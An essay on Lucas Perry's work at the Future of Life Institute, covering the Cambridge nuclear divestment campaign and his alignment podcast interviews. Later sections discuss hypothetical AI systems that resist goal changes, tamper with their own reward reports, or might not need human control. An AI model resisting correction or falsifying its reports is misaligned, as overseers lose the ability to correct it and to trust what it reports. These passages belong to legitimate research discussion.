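# Lucas Perry: from philosophy to hosting the Future of Life Institute podcast

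## Perry's philosophy degree and first projects at the Future of Life Institute

Lucas Perry worked for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from about the start of 2016 until early 2022, and became best known as the interviewer on its podcasts. FLI is a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI and nuclear weapons. MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded it with several colleagues in 2014, and Perry worked with its Boston-area members. It was still small when he arrived. Tegmark wrote in its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), that the team were "almost all volunteers working for free". FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on grants to researchers trying to keep AI beneficial.

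This work is based on the idea of existential risk, meaning a risk that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its future. A war that killed most people would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover. FLI also worked to prevent catastrophes that were not existential. In the same annual report, it said that its nuclear work opposed both human extinction and other catastrophes that endanger civilization.

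FLI published most accounts of Perry's early work, and Perry or Tegmark wrote several of them. City and pension-board documents are the main independent sources for checking these accounts.

Perry studied philosophy at Boston College, according to Long Now Boston's profile *Lucas Perry*. Learning about existential risk in college changed his career plans, his FLI colleague Tucker Davey reported in *Effective Altruism and Existential Risks* (2016). Davey doesn't mention a course, book or person that prompted the change.

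He seems to have started at FLI before he finished his degree. The conference programme *Spring Conference at MIT, Saturday, April 2, 2016* (People's Engagement, 2016) lists him under both Boston College and FLI, as a speaker in a lunchtime workshop on drawing students into nuclear disarmament. Two days after the conference, Tegmark (2016), in *Hawking Says 'Don't Bank on the Bomb' and Cambridge Votes to Divest*, called him a "Boston College philosophy major" and quoted him on empowering "other students". Neither source gives a graduation date.

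Perry appears to have joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) around the turn of 2015 and 2016. He met the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, on FLI's behalf on 19 January 2016, and in the late December 2019 podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, he said he had been at FLI for about four years. FLI's 2015 annual report also thanked him by name in a list of core team members and volunteers. That may mean he was helping before January, though FLI finished the report after the year had ended and could have added a newcomer.

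### The argument of the 2016 campus talks

In late 2016, FLI published an account of talks Perry had given at Duke University and Boston College. He wanted students to hear early about existential risk and effective altruism, two ideas that had changed his direction. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

Perry argued, as Davey reported it, that because nobody has unlimited money or time, people who want to help should put both where they achieve the most. The best choices tend to be very large problems that few others are working on, because one more person makes more difference there than in a crowded field. Existential risks are about as large as a problem can be, since they threaten everyone now alive and could cause immense suffering. They are also neglected. According to Davey, academics spend more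 time on the dung fly. Perry concluded that working to reduce these risks is "an essential part of being an effective altruist".

He told his audiences that the greatest of these risks come from people's power to change the world through technology, and named AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology. He added that some of the worst threats might still be unknown. He told students who wanted to act that they could donate, work on the problems directly, do research or campaign.

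The argument, at least in this short form, leaves out tractability, which effective altruists usually consider as well. A problem can be vast and neglected without anyone knowing how to reduce it. Someone who works on malaria or factory farming might therefore accept Perry's method but resist his conclusion, since they can count bed nets or cages, while it is much harder to show that a given talk, grant or petition has made extinction less likely. Perry had spent the first months of that year trying to show that a few people could do something about nuclear weapons from where they lived.

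### The Cambridge divestment campaign

FLI had begun exploratory work on nuclear risk in late 2015. That autumn, Tegmark invited scientists, students, disarmament organizers and possible funders to his home, according to a ZNetwork account by Joseph Gerson of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organization. Susi Snyder, who ran Don't Bank on the Bomb, joined by Skype. Her project, part of the Dutch peace organization PAX, tracks which financial institutions fund nuclear weapons producers. The group decided to try the idea on Cambridge, home to MIT.

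In *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign*, Perry (2016) wrote that FLI then searched public documents and found that Cambridge's investments supported nuclear weapons production directly and indirectly. His example was Honeywell International, which he linked to the Trident II submarine missile. One email to Mayor Denise Simmons led to the 19 January meeting, which Perry and Tegmark attended. Simmons liked the idea, and FLI drafted a resolution with her and her assistant for a council meeting on 21 March.

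In the remaining two months, the campaigners spoke to residents' groups and at a conference of Massachusetts Peace Action, a local disarmament organization, and asked supporters to email councillors and testify in person. Gerson wrote that they did this "quite quietly" to avoid alerting people in the area with ties to the arms industry.

Meanwhile FLI put together a 207-page report on the city's investments and possible replacements. The team gathered the holdings of mutual funds that market themselves as socially responsible and checked them against a database of companies and institutions involved in nuclear weapons production, much of it from Snyder's 2015 research. They also found that only nine companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were directly involved in that production, or 1.8% of the total. Perry concluded that only a tiny part of the city's portfolio would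 have to change and that divestment was "extremely feasible" even for a $1 billion pension fund. This was a rough guide, because a count of companies does not show how much money a fund has in each, but a later analysis of the fund's actual holdings gave a similar result. The City of Cambridge's *2016 City Council Index* (2016) lists three copies of a document on the retirement system's investments in nuclear weapons, dated 18 March, which was probably this report.

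The meeting of 21 March opened with about an hour of three-minute statements from the public, most of them in favour of the resolution. Tegmark presented the report, and Perry spoke too. Several councillors then backed the resolution, and one said it was irrational to profit from institutions that make everyone less safe. The vote was unanimous, which surprised the campaigners. Simmons announced the result on 2 April to an audience of about 200 at an MIT conference on reducing the dangers of nuclear war.

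Accounts differ on how much of this Perry did. Tegmark wrote that Perry "led the effort", and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016) singled him out for credit. Gerson, a coalition member from outside FLI, credited "the students and the Future of Life staff" without naming him. Perry thanked Snyder, the Harvard student Abel Corver and the MIT professor Jonathan King. Perry probably did most of the organizing, within a group that already had a professor, a ready-made method from PAX and a network of experienced local activists.

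Perry argued that divestment takes money away from the producers and marks their business as shameful, which can lead to changes in policy, as had happened with land mines and cluster munitions.

One city's divestment puts little financial pressure on producers. When a pension fund sells a share, another investor buys it, and the company has as much cash as before. A producer suffers only if so many investors stay away that raising capital becomes more expensive. The campaign's best selling point is that divesting affects too little of the portfolio for pensioners to notice much, but if that's true, it will hardly affect the companies either. Gerson conceded that divestment might not put the producers out of business, and valued it mainly as a way to teach people about nuclear danger and build political pressure. More plausibly, divestment works by stigmatizing the producers. That depends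 on publicity, so a public vote can do some good even if the fund never sells a share.

### Whether the pension fund divested

Perry's headline has Cambridge divesting $1 billion, but his article accurately describes a vote "recommending" divestment. In the policy order, reprinted in Don't Bank on the Bomb (2016), the council put itself on record against investing the retirement system's money in companies that make or upgrade nuclear weapons. It also asked the city manager to organize a public forum on divestment, and to work with the retirement board "to ensure divestment" and report back. Despite the strong wording of that last request, neither the council nor the city manager controlled the fund. The council had faced the same limit in 2013, when it could only ask the manager to urge the board to consider dropping fossil fuels, as Conway reported in the Harvard student newspaper (*City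 Council Moves To Explore Fossil Fuels Divestment*).

Others left out the qualification. Tegmark wrote that the council had "unanimously decided to divest" the fund. PAX's *City of Cambridge agrees to divest US $1 Billion* went further, describing the money as effectively unavailable to the producers.

Tegmark and Perry took the case to the retirement board on 12 September 2016. The campaign site NuclearBan.US has posted the relevant item from the Cambridge Retirement Board's *Minutes* (2016), and the Cambridge Retirement System's official list of *Meeting Minutes* confirms that the board met that day. Of the two, only Tegmark spoke, as far as the minutes show. He offered to analyse the portfolio for free and said he had found that only about 2% of the holdings were problematic, the largest being Lockheed Martin. He argued that selling them would barely affect returns and that the board could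 sell gradually, starting with the companies most directly involved.

The chairman replied that the board had a fiduciary duty to maximize returns for employees, retirees and beneficiaries, and that it could not tell its fund managers which stocks to buy or avoid. He also pointed out that, by Tegmark's own figures, a socially responsible fund run by Neuberger held shares in nuclear weapons companies. Yet Tegmark's April article had listed Neuberger among the firms catering to socially responsible investors. Tegmark answered that such labels can mislead and offered his analysis as a second opinion. Another board member, James Monagle, worried that many groups might object to many kinds of holdings, and he preferred the legislature to pass a clear ban, as it had for tobacco. The minutes of the item record no vote.

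Monagle's objection was perhaps harder to answer than the chairman's. As the Somerville Retirement Board explained in a statement on fossil fuels, state law requires a retirement board to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, and with care, skill, prudence and diligence. A prudent investor could arguably leave out 2% of a portfolio, but a board that excludes investments for one good cause needs a reason to refuse the next. It can't refuse by pointing to the small cost of the first exclusion, since each one may well cost little on its own.

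No published evidence shows that the fund ever divested, and the available evidence suggests that it did not. The Cambridge Retirement Board's *Minutes of the meeting held on November 28, 2016* (2016) record a long review of the investments but do not mention nuclear weapons. The board's *Minutes of the meeting held on December 4, 2025* (2025) show that the system had $470 million in a pooled fund that tracks the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Honeywell. The fund's manager described custom versions that exclude certain stocks, but the minutes record no decision to move to one. A law requiring divestment might not settle the matter, because, according to the manager, the state's pension regulator does not enforce the tobacco ban against pooled funds whose index includes tobacco companies.

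The claimed amount is also wrong. A billion dollars was roughly the value of the whole fund from which the council wanted those shares removed ($1.143 billion at the end of September 2016). If Tegmark's 2% was a share of that value, full divestment would have moved about $23 million.

Perry had attended the September meeting, yet in December, on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016) podcast, he still spoke of "helping the City of Cambridge to divest its $1 billion portfolio". The institute's annual report for that year, *Making a Difference* (2016), counted $1 billion as "committed to nuclear divestment". Neither statement fits what the board had told him and Tegmark. The campaign did win a unanimous public stand by the city council, two months after a first meeting with the mayor. It also cost little, since all of FLI's nuclear projects together accounted for at most 2% of the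 $2.6 million it spent that year.

The campaigners later turned to people and institutions that could decide to divest. At a public forum in Cambridge on 27 January 2018, which the City of Cambridge advertised and FLI co-sponsored, Perry spoke about divesting individual portfolios, which savers can do without a board's approval. State Representative Mike Connolly spoke about the legislature. His bill to divest state pension funds, *An Act relative to the divestment of state pension funds* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2021), went to a study order in September 2022, which usually ends a bill's progress for the session. Cole Harrison of Massachusetts Peace Action, who in 2016 had praised divestment as a way to act without waiting for politicians, was by November 2025 asking them to act, in testimony for a bill on public pension funds and weapons of mass destruction (text in Harrison, 2025, *Massachusetts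 Should Divest from Armageddon*). Divesting public pension funds is difficult across the state. A councillor in nearby Medford told WBUR (2025) that the city's own divestment ordinance left out the retirement fund "because it can't" apply there.

### Perry's other duties and his change of title

At the end of 2016, Perry introduced himself as a project coordinator. For the coming year he hoped to take divestment to more cities and universities, and to study the policies and principles that different groups were recommending for AI. He also worked on an app that lets people check whether their mutual funds hold shares in nuclear weapons producers.

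The large AI project of that winter was Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California at the start of January. Long Now Boston names Perry as one of the organizers but doesn't describe his role. About 160 people came, twice as many as attended FLI's first conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier, and the discussions led to the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI. FLI's staff and volunteers had spent months preparing the conference. The institute had very few full-time employees by then, and it did not say whether Perry was one of them.

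Long Now Boston's undated profile still calls Perry a project coordinator and already mentions the podcast on value alignment that he started in April 2018. By December 2019 he was calling himself project manager, so his title probably changed between those dates. No announcement explains the change, and the duties he described sound like a continuation of the old ones.

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast that December, he divided his work into three parts. One was supporting research on technical AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. He helped organize the review of grant applications, and he read interim reports before FLI released further money to projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. FLI had set up its 2015 grants so that most teams got a first instalment,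 with one or two more years of funding to follow if the work went well.

Another part of Perry's job was direct work on FLI's own projects. He said he usually had at least some hand in whatever the institute put out, whether in the logistics, operations, execution or original idea, and that he also did basic operations tasks to keep the institute running. The rest was advocacy. In 2016 he had directed it at city councillors, pension trustees and students, but when he described it in 2019, he talked about his podcasts and did not mention divestment.

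## Value alignment as Perry described it in 2018

Perry explained how he saw value alignment in *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry*, a Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast episode from 28 February 2018, about two months before he began his own interview series. Ariel Conn, who then hosted the podcast, interviewed him alongside Chita-Tegmark, a social psychologist and co-founder of FLI. The three colleagues had a friendly conversation, though Chita-Tegmark qualified several of Perry's answers.

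Perry defined value alignment as bringing an AI system's goals, actions, intentions and decisions into line with "what humans deem to be the good", with what people see as valuable, or with "what our ethics actually are". A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gave an example when he spoke to Perry that September in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). He said that a few hundred years ago, aligning a machine with what society wanted would have meant aligning it with what white men wanted. Such a machine would have helped to run a slave economy and still fitted the first part of Perry's definition.

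Conn began with a more everyday disagreement, between a vegetarian and an omnivore. Both can honestly say that harming animals is bad, but they mean different things by "harm". A system that learned only from their words would treat them as agreeing. If it also had records of what they ate, it could detect the difference, but that would not settle whose view it should follow. Conn also described a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible but doesn't want it to endanger anyone. That case is easier because the car only has to interpret one person's wish correctly.

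Perry distinguished value alignment from AI ethics mainly by scope. AI ethics, as he used the term, covers the effects of particular systems now and over the next ten years or so. Value alignment covers a period of decades, up to AGI, and extends into metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

Chita-Tegmark thought the difference depended on how broadly one defined alignment. If alignment only means giving AI systems people's own values, she said, it isn't enough, because people often know what they value but fail to act on it. A smoker may value health above cigarettes but keep buying them. She wanted AI to help people get better at living by their values.

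### From possible futures to a three-part problem

In Perry's argument for the importance of alignment, an intelligent agent models the world and then acts to narrow all possible futures to the ones it wants. Intelligence is therefore only a means, and ethics is needed to determine which futures are worth reaching. Some possible futures contain no intelligent life from Earth. A powerful AI system could bring one of them about by design, or by accident if its makers had misdescribed what they wanted.

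Perry's remaining premise is that whoever builds AGI first stands to gain a great deal, so developers in a race are tempted to drop safety work in favour of raw power. He said this was probably one of the biggest risks to getting alignment right.

Perry concluded that the problem has technical, ethical and governance parts. Researchers have to learn how to make AI systems do what people intend, people have to work out what to intend, and governments and developers have to coordinate so that nobody rushes. Progress on one part can't make up for failure on another, because an obedient system can still have a terrible goal and a careless laboratory can outpace a careful one.

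The argument shows how AI could cause a catastrophe, but Perry did not estimate how likely that is. He also had no answer to how researchers should divide their time and money among the three parts, or how much of ethics they need to solve.

Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI company DeepMind, divides the problem into only two parts in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). One is technical, and the other is normative, concerning the values that AI should have. In the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Perry asked him why he had left out governance. Gabriel replied that the right political institutions would depend on what kind of AI people had in mind.

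Gabriel also doubts that engineers can finish the technical work first and add the values later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. That suits utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that maximizes happiness. It is less obvious how to train a system this way to respect rights, because a right forbids some acts however much good they would do.

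This fits Perry's insistence in 2018 that the three parts depend on one another. His example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. He thought it raised questions that only law and ethics could answer. Chita-Tegmark added questions from psychology: people's preferences compete, and people may not be conscious of all of them, so it's unclear whether they can convey the right information to a machine.

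### The Long Beach workshop and the alignment map

Perry had already tried to get people in these fields talking to each other. On 9 and 10 December 2017, FLI held a workshop in Long Beach, California, with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Chita-Tegmark helped to organize it. In *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, Perry (2017) wrote that the people discussing alignment had so far been mainly technical AI researchers. He argued that even if they solved every technical problem within a few years, people would still have to decide whose values to use, whose preferences to count and whether there are any moral facts.

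After a dinner on the first evening, the participants met for one full day. They heard fifteen very short talks, followed by group discussion, in three sessions of two and a half hours each. The morning covered existing and near-term technology, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Early in the afternoon they discussed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and they ended with whose values AI should adopt.

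The speakers came from different fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the ethical challenges of superintelligence, and the writer Sam Harris argued that the usual distinction between facts and values is misleading. The philosopher Susan Anderson and her collaborator Michael Anderson presented an example of ethical behaviour in a machine. Her work on machine ethics had received NASA funding, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017).

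Perry came away thinking that "a mountain of work" remained. He said on the Future of Life Institute episode that the participants could not agree even on the minimal conditions for deploying AGI acceptably. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist who told the ethicists that he just wanted them to say what to implement in his system, but they had no agreed answer to give him. The group included some of the people most likely to know an answer, although one day of disagreement hardly proves that there isn't one.

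The workshop's practical results are hard to find. Perry had written beforehand that it would produce a collection of research problems for several disciplines to work on together, but neither he nor Chita-Tegmark mentioned such a collection in February. When Conn asked what should happen next, Perry said he had no concrete ideas, though he wanted more collaboration and some formal way of coordinating it. The Future of Life Institute discussed the workshop on its year-end podcast but did not mention it in its *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report*.

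On the workshop's main day, Perry introduced the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, an interactive tree of concepts with branches for technical safety, ethics and governance. He had made it with help from colleagues at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), including Jessica Cussins and Richard Mallah. Readers can hover over a concept for its definition, click on it for a discussion, and follow orange lines to related topics. Perry hoped that safety researchers would use it to learn some metaethics, and that ethicists would use it to learn how inverse reinforcement learning works.

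Perry's map was probably an extension of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, which covers only technical research. The introductions to the two maps share much of their wording. It is unclear how the three colleagues divided the work. The map helps readers see that a technical question touches on a moral one, but researchers can't use a tree of concepts to decide which question to answer first or to settle the disagreements at Long Beach.

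### Whether alignment depends on metaethics

Conn asked whether anyone could ever solve the alignment problem, or whether people would have to keep working on it. Perry answered that this "really depends on your metaethics". According to moral realism, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If that's right, he said, there may be an objectively good end to aim AI at. People who knew that end and had also dealt with the technical and governance parts would have solved the problem. If there is no such end, alignment is a process that goes on indefinitely. He mentioned error theory, the view that all moral claims are false. He thought people could in principle solve the technical and governance parts either way.

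Moral realism helps less than this answer suggests. Engineers can't use a moral truth until someone discovers it, and whoever discovers it still has to convince everyone else. The task could still have an end if realism is false. Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on what that person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. On that view, value depends on human wants, but designers would still have a fixed target as long as those better-informed wants eventually stopped changing.

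Gabriel argues that the metaethical debate has "limited significance" for alignment because, in practice, designers can only align AI with somebody's beliefs about value. Those beliefs might reflect moral truths or simply help communities cooperate, and either would be a reason to use them.

Gabriel also thinks that finding the true moral theory would not be enough. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how to live, whatever the evidence. Someone who built one theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejected it, which he regards as a form of domination. He cites Perry's interview with MacAskill for the opposing idea that a long period of reflection might reveal the true theory.

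Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair. They might already support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people defend human rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights promote welfare. Designers could also ask what rules people would choose for AI from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would choose safety, and perhaps a requirement that AI benefit the worst off. Or people could vote on principles after public debate.

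This method could resolve some of the differences between Conn's vegetarian and omnivore. They could easily agree that a household robot should cook whatever each of them asks for. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an AI system that manages farms should raise animals for slaughter, and the animals, which have the most at stake, can't take part in the agreement. Gabriel himself asks whether animals' interests count.

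He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. But judging a whole society to be wrong requires some standard besides what its members agreed on. That standard could come from moral realism or from the idea of what people would want on better reflection.

Gabriel is probably right that developers can choose principles without first settling metaethics. But Perry's claim holds in a weaker form, because metaethics still matters to whether later revisions of those principles could get closer to a correct answer or would only be a series of agreements.

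Perry did not tell Conn which view he held. In September 2018 he told MacAskill that good and bad might be an "evolutionary fiction" that helped people survive but was not a real property of their experiences. MacAskill put the chance that nothing matters at about 50%, but also defended a form of realism. Perry said this cheered him up, but that he should be wary of his own wish for value to be objective.

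His worry resembles what philosophers call an evolutionary debunking argument. If natural selection gave people certain moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, people would probably hold them whether or not they were true. An AI system that learned its values from people could inherit the same errors. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments raise difficulties for both stating and solving the alignment problem. Perry later discussed the place of objective ethics in alignment with the philosophers Peter Singer, in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, and Peter Railton, in the institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*.

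### Human control over a more moral machine

In the February episode, Conn read a remark from Paula Boddington's book on codes of ethics for AI. Boddington wrote that if people need AI to help them make better moral decisions, that casts doubt on attempts to keep humans in control of AI forever. Perry was sympathetic, and hoped that successful alignment would produce AI that was less biased, more rational and more compassionate than people. He said that if it did, he was "not really sure what the point is" of keeping any meaningful human control.

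Chita-Tegmark agreed that control might matter little if AGI were more moral than people. Until then she thought it very important, because people should not take themselves out of the loop before they have tested a system properly. Perry immediately agreed. He had already said that alignment meant making machines "corrigible and robust and docile", which includes letting people correct them, so his doubt about the need for control concerned a later stage.

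Perry went on to say that people today are probably doing terrible things that they can't see as wrong, as slaveholders once did, and he mentioned factory farming and extreme inequality. Such blind spots would make it hard for people to test whether a machine was more moral than they are. If a system refused to help run a slaughterhouse, its testers would have to rely on the judgement Perry distrusted to decide whether it had found a moral truth they had missed or had malfunctioned.

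Control may also be worth keeping for its own sake. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance might want to preserve it partly because they value their own freedom. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's AI model Claude should behave, for now prohibits Claude from undermining appropriate human oversight, even to prevent a much more dangerous bioweapons attack by someone else.

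### Suffering, racing and Perry's hopes for consciousness

The worst outcome Perry could imagine was suffering on an astronomical scale, the danger of which is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. In his example, he assumed that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain, so a computer running the right processes could have experiences. A misaligned superintelligence might then create vast numbers of suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance in simulations it ran to learn something. Because computers work faster than neurons, such a mind might experience much more than a second of pain in each second of real time.

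Perry did not know how likely this was, and the argument depends on an unsettled question about consciousness. He classified s-risks as a kind of existential risk. That is true of suffering that ruins the whole future, but a civilization could also flourish while causing enormous suffering in some of its computers.

Perry thought an existential catastrophe would most likely come from a race to build AGI. He compared the danger to nuclear weapons, which countries find very hard to give up once they have them. A country that disarms alone may feel less safe, even if everyone would be safer without the weapons. Similarly, a developer that slows down alone may just let a rival win. Perry wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and real global coordination before such a race became too hard to stop. In December 2019, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, he still called preventing an arms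 race in autonomous weapons a crucial first step, because failure there would make later agreements on AI harder.

On the same podcast, he explained why he did this work. He said that human experience, from the worst misery to the greatest joy and love, is probably a very small part of what is possible, and that there are billions of years left to explore the rest. He hoped that AI would be the next stage in the evolution of life, solve existential risk, and then optimize the world for the most meaningful and profound states of consciousness.

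This hope depends heavily on ethical assumptions. Someone who cares most about rights, or about people running their own lives, might not want a superintelligence to optimize the world for states of consciousness, however profound. Perry sometimes asked himself what a universe is good for if not ever higher states of conscious wellbeing, and he wasn't sure of the answer.

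## The AI Alignment Podcast from April 2018

Perry's first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on giving AI systems the right goals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), dated 4 April, Perry told listeners that he was starting a series of conversations with technical and nontechnical researchers, and that one of the questions was what "value-aligned" ought to mean. The institute's podcast feed gives 25 April for the episode.

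Early on, Perry asked Hadfield-Menell whether inverse reinforcement learning was an empirical way of doing descriptive ethics, or finding out what somebody actually values. Hadfield-Menell said that was one way to see it, but he usually thought of it as a way to model behaviour. The programmer assumes that a person is pursuing some goal and uses that assumption to predict what the person will do in new surroundings. Later in the series, Perry often asked which part of ethics a piece of machine learning belonged to.

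Hadfield-Menell also described a mathematical model of a robot with an off switch. If the robot is unsure of its goal and believes that the person in charge is perfectly rational, it will always let that person switch it off. The guarantee fails if the person is even slightly irrational. Perry asked how anyone could find the right degree of obedience in a world of seven or eight billion people. Hadfield-Menell replied that he was still trying to understand the case of one robot and one person.

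Perry planned to release an episode on the 15th of each month or the first Monday after, according to *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). Ariel Conn's general podcast, which she had hosted since July 2016, came out at the end of the month and covered all of FLI's concerns, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Both shows used the same feed. Perry kept roughly to his schedule in 2018, but the feed has no episode of his for May or November.

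FLI promised guests from machine learning, governance, ethics, philosophy and psychology. In the first year, Perry mostly interviewed computer scientists and philosophers. He also interviewed the psychologist Joshua Greene, but no governance specialists. In August 2018, Conn interviewed Allan Dafoe about the global governance of AI. Perry meanwhile made three episodes in a row on moral philosophy, and in the third he said he hoped to turn to strategy and technical work. Five of his next six episodes were with technical researchers.

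### Audience and editing

On FLI's team podcast in December 2019, Perry said he wanted to broaden the discussion of alignment for technical experts and other interested people, and to bring in any discipline that could inform the problem.

On the same Future of Life Institute episode, Ian Rusconi, who edited and produced the podcasts, explained how he prepared the interviews. They were not studio recordings, so he first had to remove noise, echo and clicks. He then cut the breathing, the "ums" and the dead space, which could sometimes halve a conversation's length before he removed any content. He also cut digressions, even interesting ones, because he thought listeners with nothing to look at needed a tighter story. The published interviews are therefore tidier than the originals, and some of Perry's questions may be missing.

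Rusconi, a colleague speaking on FLI's own podcast, admired how Perry and Conn went into technical detail but still explained the jargon. He called this a "tightrope act" between specialists and a popular audience, and said they neither talked down to the public nor bored the experts. The balance varied a good deal. Perry warned listeners that the later interview with Peter Railton was "pretty philosophy heavy", and the technical episodes could be just as demanding.

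Perry said in December 2019 that the most popular episode so far was the one with the philosopher Peter Singer, followed closely by the interview with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson on consciousness and Rohin Shah's two-part overview of technical alignment. He gave no listening figures. The Singer episode had been out for half a year longer than the other two, which may explain some of its lead.

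### Peter Singer on self-evident moral truths

Perry introduced the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018) by complaining that people who discuss alignment usually neglect moral philosophy. He thought technical researchers needed it too. If a system learns from many people's preferences, for instance, someone has to decide how to combine them.

Perry first asked how Singer's metaethics had changed. Singer had started in the 1960s as an emotivist, believing that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. At Oxford he adopted the view of his teacher R. M. Hare, who held that a moral judgement is a kind of command, and that anyone who makes one must be willing to apply it regardless of who is on the receiving end. A man who prescribes that another should be his slave must accept slavery for himself if their positions are reversed.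 But Hare thought this requirement came from the meaning of moral words, so a selfish person could escape it by not using them. Singer wanted to say that such a person was reasoning badly.

The work of Derek Parfit and Henry Sidgwick eventually persuaded him that a few moral principles are self-evident to anyone who reflects on them carefully, much as truths of logic are. One is that similar interests matter equally, whoever has them.

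Perry spent much of the interview on the word "self-evident". He asked why Sam Harris, who thinks science can establish moral conclusions, couldn't also say that once people know what suffering is like, it is self-evident that there ought to be less of it. Singer admitted that the two positions are close, but insisted that describing suffering and judging that people ought to reduce it are separate steps.

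Perry also asked whether self-evidence might be an illusion left over from evolution, a worry he had raised with William MacAskill a month earlier. Singer agreed that evolution explains some moral reactions, such as disgust at incest even when it harms nobody. But he couldn't see why it would lead anyone to give strangers' interests equal weight, since that seems bad for one's own survival and reproduction. Thinkers in many cultures have still arrived at something like this principle. Singer thought they had reached it by reasoning, as people did with higher mathematics, which has no obvious survival value either.

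This argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution and insight into moral truth aren't the only possible explanations. People who live in large societies have practical reasons to want rules that strangers will accept, and several cultures could have valued impartiality for that reason. Instead of raising this objection, Perry asked how reason finds the right starting principles. Singer said that people can reflect on a principle, discuss it with others and look for biases behind their belief, then see whether they can still deny it. Perry replied that self-evidence seemed to him like a feeling, possibly a product of evolution, and that he didn't know if he could always trust it. Singer accepted that he might be mistaken, but said he had looked for evolutionary explanations of these principles and not really found any.

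Perry rarely stated his own moral views in the interview, but he did when he and Singer imagined aliens who had discovered the same moral truths as humans. Perry described them as hedonistic consequentialists, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they cause. Singer said reason wouldn't necessarily take them that far, and Perry replied, "I think they should be."

He saved most of his thoughts on AI for a monologue after the interview. He was most struck by how much people disagreed about ethics even after years of thought. He said that AI researchers at that time put the chance of human-level AI by mid-century at about 50%, and that nobody was going to settle ethics by then. He hoped instead that engineers and governments would manage to build a modestly aligned system and then "pull the brakes", so that people could work out what they wanted before going further.

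Perry said that if Singer was right, a system trained on human behaviour would learn the moral thinking of beings who are only partly rational. It could find out where they agree, but they might agree on something false. A fully rational AGI might discover the moral truths for itself, but Perry wondered what explanation would ever convince people that it had.

### Rohin Shah's overview of technical research

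Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and wrote a weekly newsletter that summarized alignment research. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, released in April 2019, Perry first asked him to sort the technical approaches by organization and explain the philosophy behind each. Shah said CHAI mostly worked on getting AI systems to do what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thought researchers were still too confused about intelligence to do that reliably, and wanted a theory first.

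Perry asked Shah to begin with MIRI, whose work seemed the most unusual. MIRI was studying the fact that any real agent is part of the world it acts on. Perry objected that engineers control what goes into an AI system and what comes out, so the boundary between system and world should be clear. Shah agreed that it was clear for the systems of 2019, but he described a future stock-trading system whose goal is to maximize the number in a bank account. If it were intelligent enough, it might feed itself false reports of profits or change the number directly.

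They then discussed how a system that can alter itself might keep the same goal. Shah's example was an agent that only wants to fetch coffee. It will resist anyone who tries to make it want tea, because an agent that wants tea won't fetch coffee. Perry asked whether people would need to change a machine's goals as they came to understand the world and their own values better. Shah said that was a different approach from the one he was describing. Perry's question points to a problem with stable goals, because a machine that resists changes to its goal also resists correction of any moral mistake its designers made when they chose it.

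Perry thought the field was so young that it should be in a stage of "maximum exploration", with more people learning about all the approaches before they picked one. Shah agreed but pointed out that he was one of the few people doing this, and that better criticism would probably come from someone who wasn't.

Near the end, Perry asked whether any researchers questioned the usual picture of an AI system as an object separate from the person it helps. Shah didn't know of any, and said his whole overview was about aligning one system with one person and treated everyone else as part of the environment. Perry said that the full alignment problem was then "just the question of civilization". Shah preferred to call this broader problem "beneficial AI" rather than alignment. They hardly disagreed about what needed doing, but Shah's definition of alignment covered only one of the three parts of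 the problem that Perry had described in 2018.

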